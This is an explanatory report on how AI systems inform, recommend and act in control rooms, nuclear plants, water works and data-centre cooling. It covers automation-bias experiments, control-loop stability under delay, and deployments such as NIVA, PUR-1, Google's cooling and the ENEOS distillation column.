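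A simple safeguard against this failure is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm software sends every few seconds. If the signal stops, a separate warning goes off. The heartbeat has to come from the part of the software that processes alarms, because a server can appear healthy while its alarms are frozen, as FirstEnergy's did after it was restarted. A heartbeat would not expose an AI detector that is running normally but fails to recognise a new kind of fault. Engineers can test for that by feeding in simulated faults and checking that the operator hears an alarm, but this covers only the faults they think of.

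### Assistants in nuclear plants and grid control rooms

Much of the AI that US nuclear plants have recently adopted to inform workers searches documents. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the country's commercial plants after a six-month pilot. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes its two parts. One answers plain-language questions from regulations, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning, so a worker who asks about a sticking valve can find a report that describes the valve as "slow to close". The company's related product, Neutron, works inside a plant and reads that plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

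Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in *IEEE Spectrum* that most of the 94 US reactors have accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations. The report says that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) and the language models of a competitor, Nuclearn, "report to humans" and are not involved in running the plant. They therefore can't move a control rod or change a setpoint. That could change depending on what other software they are connected to. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists the Model Context Protocol in the proposed design. This protocol is a standard way of linking language models to other software, and such links can carry commands as well as searches.

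NIVA's answers cite the records they draw on, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. Citations let an engineer check what an answer contains, but they don't help her find what the search missed. If NIVA returns three reports of pump failures but misses a fourth that describes her pump exactly, every citation will still be correct. She could in principle search by hand, but few people will spend hours doing so to check the results. At Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant, Atomic Canyon's software indexes an archive of more than two billion pages, and the plant's owner wants to cut search times from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

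Atomic Canyon also plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant that, according to NEI Magazine, would suggest likely points of failure and guide staff through a problem step by step. This guidance would make it a recommending system, even if it still had no connection to the equipment.

Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a research system that lets power grid operators ask questions in ordinary language. It reads and interprets the results of established grid-analysis programs, so operators don't have to piece them together from several screens. Argonne says it also gives recommendations, which goes beyond informing, but operators make the decisions and GridMind does not change grid settings itself.

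*Control Room of the Future*, a presentation by Choi from another US government laboratory, explains why such tools have trouble entering real control rooms. Utilities' security rules keep the tools off the cloud, confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they need for training, and that data may not include the extreme events that matter most. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Investigators of the 2003 blackout used phone recordings and computer logs to reconstruct the afternoon almost minute by minute. If an AI had been filtering information without telling operators, investigators would also need a record of what it left out.

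### How far read-only access protects

Read-only access is one of the strongest safeguards against an AI tool acting directly on equipment. A tool with no path to the equipment cannot open a valve, even if its output is wrong or someone has hacked it. Engineers can enforce this with hardware that carries data in only one direction.

It does nothing about an operator who acts on false information, or who fails to act because the false information looks normal. How much that matters depends on whether she has a second source. If NIVA gives an engineer the wrong pressure limit for next week's pump repair, she has the original document, her colleagues and several days to notice the error. The reactor's automatic shutdown system also works from its own sensors and doesn't use NIVA. The Riverside operator had no second source, because the software had hidden the falling tank level.

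A second source of information protects people only if they will believe it when it contradicts the first. FirstEnergy's operators had second sources and explained them away. The second source also has to stay in use, and a company whose AI monitor has worked for three years may well stop sending someone to look at the pump. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

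A plant owner can measure how much its operators depend on a tool by disabling it without warning in a training simulator and timing how long they take to notice. At FirstEnergy, 88 minutes passed between the last valid alarm and an operator telling the computer staff that something was wrong. A fourth transmission line failed 24 minutes later.

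## AI that recommends actions under time pressure

A recommendation goes further than a forecast or an alarm because it names an action for a person to take or authorise. If the tank at the water works is draining fast, the operator may have to accept or refuse the recommendation before she has worked out whether it is right.

Four arrangements are common. The AI can list possible actions or propose just one, and the operator then carries out whatever she decides on. It can also perform the action itself, either once the operator approves it (level 5 on the 1978 scale) or unless she vetoes it (level 6).

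Suppose the AI at the water works concludes at two in the morning that a main has burst on the east side and that the tank will be empty in 20 minutes. The operator is outside listening to a noisy pump and misses the AI's message.

| Arrangement | What it takes to close the valve | If she does nothing and the main has burst | If she does nothing and a flow meter is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | She picks an option and closes the valve | The tank empties | No harm |
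| One proposed action | She closes the valve | The tank empties | No harm |
| Approval | She presses "accept" | The tank empties | No harm |
| Veto | Nothing | The valve closes and the tank survives | The east side loses its water for no reason |

Requiring the operator's approval protects the town from a wrong recommendation, but the system can't act if she is away. With a veto, it acts unless she stops it. The company has to judge whether a wrong action or a missed one would be worse. If the east side is 300 houses, a veto may be enough, because she can reopen the valve an hour later and apologise. If it includes the hospital, it may be better to require approval and install a louder bell.

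With a veto, the system also acts whenever the operator doesn't respond, whatever the reason. If her screen froze, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, she would never see the countdown and every action would go ahead. Designers could start the countdown only once she acknowledges the message, but then the veto would lose its advantage, because the system could no longer act while she is outside.

### Following the machine and missing what it misses

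The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

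Eighty students flew a very simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced such events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid was correct for 88, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

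| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |
| Missed, of the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 (65%) | None given |

The aid improved the average score, which by itself would make it look worth buying. But when it failed, the students who had it did much worse than those without it, so they were a poor backup. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 percent on average when it had announced 94 percent of events. Their doubts evidently didn't lead them to check the aid when it failed.

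A follow-up experiment tested remedies on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to every instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error to them cut the wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events. A trained crew might do better, because the students had nothing at stake and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. However, Skitka says that a parallel simulator study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

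### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people's failure to keep checking is only part of the explanation. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. A quarter worked unaided. The rest had an aid that either diagnosed the fault, diagnosed it and listed the steps to take, or diagnosed it and carried out the steps once the student approved.

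For hours the aids worked well, and students who had one found nearly every fault, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. Then the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students using them ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Each of the three types of aid misled between five and seven of its 14 users, but the groups were too small to show which type is worse.

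Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had looked at everything but followed the wrong advice, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Software that logs whether an operator opened the right screens would therefore have recorded their checks as thorough.

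The second experiment also tested the most effective remedy in this group of studies, which was to let half the students see the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 students followed its wrong advice at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The students who had seen the early failure regained their trust in the aid over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it almost completely. The session lasted a few hours at most, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive a year of good advice.

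Approval may encourage haste in a way that a veto doesn't. The students whose aid carried out the repair on approval accepted the correct diagnosis in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the others, and skipped more of the laborious checks. Manzey and colleagues contrast this with a 2002 experiment on a very similar task, in which the aid acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators with the veto checked more than those who had to carry out the aid's proposals themselves. One possible reason is that accepting quickly gets the problem fixed sooner, whereas checking during the veto period doesn't delay the repair. This explanation is only a guess, because the veto experiment didn't separate this effect from those of practice and differences in time pressure. If it is right, making operators wait briefly before they can accept would remove the incentive to rush, in emergencies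 that allow time for a delay.

How firmly an aid recommends an action also seems to matter. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 command-and-control experiment in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a single best decision.

### Seconds to identify an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile in ten rounds, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

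People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners that fades with knowledge. However, the rate includes changes in response to good advice, so it measures reliance rather than mistakes. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people got 53 percent right, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking anyone's advice.

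In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, cadets had a predicted 8 percent chance of switching to its answer, against 18 percent for the public. Cadets had also scored higher in practice, at 77 percent against 52, but the difference in switching remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The study can't establish that military training caused the difference.

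According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, roughly 1,580 and 520. If the totals include all those rounds, people who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

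### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its advice in fluent, confident sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that this worsens automation bias but found no study that tested it directly.

Doctors do follow wrong advice from such models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed this automation bias. In one such trial, by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other group, although all the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

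Written cases don't reproduce the time pressure of seeing a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study from September 2026, came closer to the pace of real work. A voice-based system made suggestions during the consultation, while the physician was still asking questions and forming a first impression of the illness. The study reports a sign of overreliance here too. Advice this early could be especially hard to check, because the doctor doesn't yet have her own opinion to compare it with.

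Few of these experiments reveal what a deadline does, because most gave everyone the same one.

| Experiment | Time limit | Did the researchers vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | 10 seconds for each gauge warning | No |
| Manzey and colleagues | None, but the fault got worse while students worked | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 10 or 7 seconds | Yes, but together with how much of the aircraft was visible |
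| Kahn and colleagues | 10 or 7 seconds | Yes, with the same complication |
| Qazi and colleagues | 75 minutes for six cases | No |

People in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but either the shorter time or the poorer picture could explain this. Horowitz and Kahn didn't set out to test the effect of time pressure because they treat it as settled by earlier research. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) looks at how much time people have and when they get access to the language model. It is about critical thinking, so it is more relevant to an analyst with a report due than to an operator responding to a draining tank.

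### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as spotting tumours and writing text, they used a standardised difference:

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

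A g of 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Team compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The better one, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better one, when AI was better | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them made the results worse. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55 percent for people, 73 percent for the AI, and 69 percent for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues did not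 report time pressure among the factors they compared.

This looks like a case for removing the operator once the AI is better than she is. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a plant owner can't. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. The operator refuses 6 of the 10, and she also refuses 5 percent of the good ones, about 50. Accuracy drops from 99 percent to 95, so she has made the team worse by the usual measure. She has also cut the number of wrong actions from 10 to 4. In general, her check is worth having if

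e·c·H > (1 − e)·r·D

where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of those she refuses, r the share of good proposals she refuses, H the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from refusing a right one. With these numbers, a wrong action has to be more than about eight times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. For the disinfectant dose it easily could be. Time pressure weakens the case, because a hurried operator catches fewer errors, and because refusing a good proposal costs more when the tank has ten minutes left.

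### Überlingen and the Patriot batteries

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two such systems detect a conflict, they exchange signals so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend. TCAS recommends a single manoeuvre to the pilots but can't perform it.

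| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

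The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advice was to climb. A colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two screens, with his usual conflict warning switched off for maintenance, and he didn't know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advice and descended too. The German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice, but they also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

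On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot, which tracks and classifies objects in the sky, had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft but got no reply, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary, the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because part of their communications equipment hadn't arrived. The ministry thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

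Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the soldiers had meant only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two shootdowns to a chain of human and machine failures, to which a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed.

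Always obeying the machine would have saved everyone over Überlingen but not the Tornado's crew, while always doubting it might have saved the Tornado but would not have made the Tupolev's pilots climb. Kahn and colleagues cite another air defence case, in which doubting the machine was fatal. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. They say that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

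Since Überlingen, international aviation rules have required pilots to follow TCAS instructions even if a controller says the opposite. This makes sense because TCAS does one narrow job using signals from the other aircraft, and its advice works only if both crews follow it. None of this applied to the Patriot, which had to guess the identity of an object that didn't answer. People who aren't under time pressure can sometimes decide in advance whether operators should obey or question a particular machine on a particular kind of decision.

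### What makes a human check real

A person who can press "refuse" is a safeguard only if she also has information that didn't come from the AI, enough time to use it, the skill to judge it and the freedom to say no.

A model's explanation of its own recommendation is not independent information. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model, while links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. At the water works, a pressure gauge on the east side that doesn't feed the AI would help the operator more than a paragraph from the AI explaining its diagnosis of a burst main.

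The operator needs time to look, think and act. How much time is available depends on the process and on how many other proposals are waiting. Two minutes is enough to read one gauge, but not if five proposals arrive in that time.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

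Whether an operator is free to refuse a recommendation depends mostly on the organisation. If the manager of the water works wants a written reason for every refusal but not for an acceptance, a tired operator will accept. She also needs something to do after refusing, such as running the pump by hand at a known safe speed. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming at them.

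People can miss an aid's error even when all four conditions are met. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the students had the raw readings, no fixed deadline, a training session the day before and instructions to check the aid's diagnoses. Even so, 18 of 42 ordered the wrong repair.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, uses findings like these to argue that policies calling for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions give a false sense of security, because people mostly can't do what the policies ask. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He says the requirement makes a faulty tool look acceptable and leaves the blame with the employee who accepted its recommendation. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to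 public review before using the algorithm.

One reply is that most experiments gave participants no chance to learn how to oversee the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants whether their answers had been right. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than that partner (g = +0.30), although the uncertainty includes zero. No study varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Some operators also get little feedback in practice. An operator who refuses to close a valve finds out within the hour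 whether the main had burst, but a Patriot crew may never learn what a missile they let pass went on to hit.

Berger and colleagues show how oversight might improve, and Green asks for proof that it has. The two positions are compatible, and the experiments suggest how the company could get that proof. It could put wrong proposals into its operators' simulator sessions, which would both train and test them, and record how many wrong and how many right proposals they refuse. It would have to decide beforehand what score is too low. Students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions after Skitka had explained automation bias to them.

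## AI that acts inside a control loop

If the operator at the water works accepts nearly all of the AI's proposals, her manager may ask why it has to wait for her approval. If the company drops the approval step, it still has to decide what kind of command the AI may send.

### Setpoints, actuators and control logic

A closed-loop AI can change a setpoint, command an actuator or rewrite the control logic (the program that the plant's controllers run). Each successive action leaves less conventional equipment between the AI and the process.

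| What the AI changes | At the water works | What it can damage | What remains beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setpoint | The target level for the tank | The service, because the controllers will hold a bad target | The ordinary controllers, interlocks (rules that block particular commands) and the protection system |
| An actuator | The speed of the pump motor | The equipment too, because abrupt commands can burst the main | Interlocks and the protection system |
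| The control logic | The program in the computer beside the pump | All of this, plus any limits and alarms in that program | Whatever the AI can't reprogram, such as a float switch wired to the pump's power supply |

An operator can undo a bad setpoint by typing in the old one, and can stop bad motor commands by disconnecting the AI. Neither fix works once the AI has changed the controller's program, because the new program keeps running without the AI. Stuxnet, malicious software that human attackers wrote to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges, rewrote the programs in industrial controllers and hid the changes from engineers who inspected them.

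The permitted range matters too: an AI that may only move the tank's setpoint between 3.8 and 4.2 metres can't do much harm.

### Danger from delay alone

A control loop can become dangerous even if every sensor works and every correction suits the reading behind it. Let x be the tank's distance from its target level, in centimetres. At each step, the controller reads x and makes a correction 1.2 times as large in the opposite direction:

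x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t)

If the tank starts 10 cm too high, the next errors are −2, 0.4 and −0.08 cm. The controller overshoots slightly each time, but the error quickly shrinks toward zero.

Now suppose the reading arrives one step late, perhaps because it has to travel to a distant data centre and back. The controller follows the same rule with the older number:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t−1)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
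|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading up to date | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 (and 10 before) | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

At step 1 the level is 2 cm too low, but the controller is still responding to the earlier reading of 10 cm too high, so it takes out another 12 cm. The swings grow by about 10 percent a step on average until the tank overflows or runs dry.

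The size of the correction that a loop can tolerate falls quickly with delay. In this example, the error dies away only if the multiplier (1.2 here) stays below these limits:

| Age of the reading | Multiplier must be below |
|---|---|
| Up to date | 2 |
| One step old | 1 |
| Two steps old | 0.62 |
| Three steps old | 0.45 |

A controller that makes smaller corrections handles delayed readings better. With a multiplier of 0.25 and a reading one step old, the error falls from 10 to 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9. However, the controller also responds more slowly to a burst main. Engineers can also have it account for commands it has already sent whose effects don't yet show in the readings, which works as long as its model of the tank is right.

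Giving an AI better judgement about water demand would not stop the oscillation. Replacing a model that runs on a computer beside the pump with a larger model in another state could even cause the oscillation, if the larger model takes longer to answer.

### What learning adds

A learned controller can also fail because its own actions lead it into situations missing from its training data. Suppose developers train a model to copy the best operator at the water works. She never lets the tank fall below three metres, so her records contain no example of what to do below that level. If the model runs the pump slightly too slowly and the tank drops below three metres, its next command is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong command would take the tank further from anything in the records.

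Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how far such errors can compound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let the model err with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations that the expert's records cover, and let a bad step cost at most 1. If mistakes had no after-effects, they would add about εT to the cost over T steps. But a mistake at the first step may spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second may spoil T − 1, and so on:

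ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The total grows with the square of the number of steps, T, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound of εT², where ε is the error rate. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 100 steps, the total would be about 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated and about 5, or 50 times as much, if they compounded. The higher figure is a worst case. In a process that returns to normal by itself, most mistakes stay small.

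Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy in 2011. Developers let the model act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, and add her answers to the training data. Under suitable conditions, the model's total error then grows roughly in proportion to T.

Collecting such examples on a real tank could empty it, so developers often use a simulator. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that its cooling controller was trained offline because a controller learning on live equipment might let the servers overheat. In this trial-and-error training, called reinforcement learning, the controller learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but only those the simulator reproduces. If the simulated waterworks has no measurement delay, the best multiplier is 1, which removes any error in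 one step. In a real tank with readings one step old, the same controller makes the water level swing between 10 cm too high and 10 cm too low forever.

The plant also changes after training. Pumps wear out, pipes clog and new houses add demand. Retraining on recent data helps, but the controller's own choices determine what that data contains, so a controller that never runs the spare pump gets no data on how that pump performs. Retraining also replaces the rule that engineers tested, so a controller that retrains every night can behave differently each morning even though nobody has edited its program.

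### A research reactor with a very small rod

In July 2026 a reinforcement-learning model adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the control loop linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The researchers first ran the loop with a conventional automatic controller and then with the model, which moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

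The software controlled an actuator directly, but a weak one. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same rod. It holds indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and its movements change the chain reaction only slightly. The reactor's three main control rods belong to a separate control system with a one-way data link, so the software can read the reactor's instruments but cannot send commands to the main rods. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's own safety controls kept final authority throughout.

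The software must also receive data, calculate and respond within one second, the length of PUR-1's control cycle. Theos and colleagues measured an average of 390 milliseconds for encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals, which left 610 milliseconds for everything else. Most of their calculations fitted within that time. Showing the reactor core in three dimensions sometimes took longer, but the calculation behind the display was fast enough, so they could update the picture less often.

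Their measurements of the auxiliary rod's position were noisy, partly because the ultrasonic sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects. They moved the sensor and averaged its readings over time. Averaging reduces noise but adds delay. The mean of the last five readings in effect gives the rod's position two readings ago, so a controller tuned for current readings may overcorrect.

Over two full cycles of raising and lowering the power, the combined estimate of reactor power from the team's models differed from the measured value by 9.2 percent on average. Theos and colleagues warn that models trained on historical or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor moves beyond the conditions in that data. They recommend checking the models regularly against new measurements and recalibrating or retraining them where necessary.

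A related design for PUR-1 tries to filter out bad actions before they reach the rod. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, outlined it in a presentation that March. Fixed rules first restrict the available actions, and a learned model forecasts the result of each one that remains. The software then discards any action predicted to exceed a safety constraint and picks the highest-scoring one left. The filter depends on the accuracy of the forecast, so it offers the least protection in unfamiliar conditions.

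The July demonstration is good evidence that a learned controller can run a reactor actuator from another state, but only weak evidence that one could safely control the main rods of a power station, where a wrong movement would matter far more.

### Google's cooling, from advice to direct control

Cooling in Google's data centres went from AI recommendations to direct AI control within two years. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment, and operators checked and carried out each recommendation. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve the energy savings without them.

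The 2018 version took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, chose one and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system would automatically move to a neutral state, making the transfer gradually to avoid sudden changes.

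Gamble and Gao list eight such mechanisms. They also say that Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range would give the AI more authority without changing the kind of command it sends.

Energy savings at Google's data centres rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later, compared with their historical performance. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding comparison to test a similar algorithm at a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. They did this partly by alternating days between the AI and the existing controls, so that both faced similar weather. The AI saved about 9 percent of the cooling plant's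 energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. The buildings and equipment differed from Google's, so these lower figures don't show that Google's figures were wrong.

The buildings' AI worked mostly through setpoints, though it could also turn equipment on and off. Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible actions. Several neural networks predicted the effects of each, and the AI rejected an action unless

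predicted value + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 8°C, α is 1 and the networks predict 7.6°C on average. The action passes if their predictions typically differ by 0.3°C and fails if they differ by 0.5°C. This makes the AI cautious where the networks disagree. But all of them learned from the same data, so in unfamiliar conditions they may agree on a wrong answer.

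Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day. To keep the data varied, the AI sometimes chose an action because its predicted effects were uncertain, as long as it passed the filter. The researchers allowed small violations of some limits because they couldn't guarantee that temperature predictions would hold. Such violations are tolerable when a shopping centre gets slightly too warm, and the building's own control system checked each command again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI handed control back to the conventional rules when it found no safe action.

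The survey does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been a predictive model combined with a search for the best action. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own core algorithm reinforcement learning and say it is similar to the one used in the data centres. The distinction makes little difference to the system's authority, since either kind of software would have chosen the action and carried it out.

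Other data-centre operators now use AI for cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) reported that this use is increasing, but warned that advertised savings are hard to compare and may not predict the savings at another site. The best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40 percent.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, reinforcement learning has controlled two valves in routine production for more than four years. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from similar chemicals, and the liquid in the column has to stay near a set level while the process uses as much waste heat as possible. Before then, conventional controllers hadn't managed this well, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

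Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the plant's engineers moved to direct control in stages. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's sponsorship, describes them:

1. The AI learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers examined its behaviour. If they couldn't explain an action, they went back to training.
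2. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposed valve settings and typed in those they accepted.
3. The AI took over the valves, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed on, and operators could switch the AI off.

The AI first ran the column for 35 days from 17 January 2022. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that several operators telephoned a colleague during that time to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They let it continue, and it kept the level within 5 percent of the target. The operators had no quick way to tell whether an unfamiliar action was a discovery or a mistake, but they had a separate safety system and could return to the normal mode of operation, which made waiting less risky.

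Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after about a year of testing, and reported a 40 percent cut in the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. It also called the AI robust to changes in the plant because the same model remained usable after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later wrote that a new version started in April 2022, after what seems to be the same shutdown. The year of stable operation that followed therefore mostly tested the new version, though the old model may well have worked.

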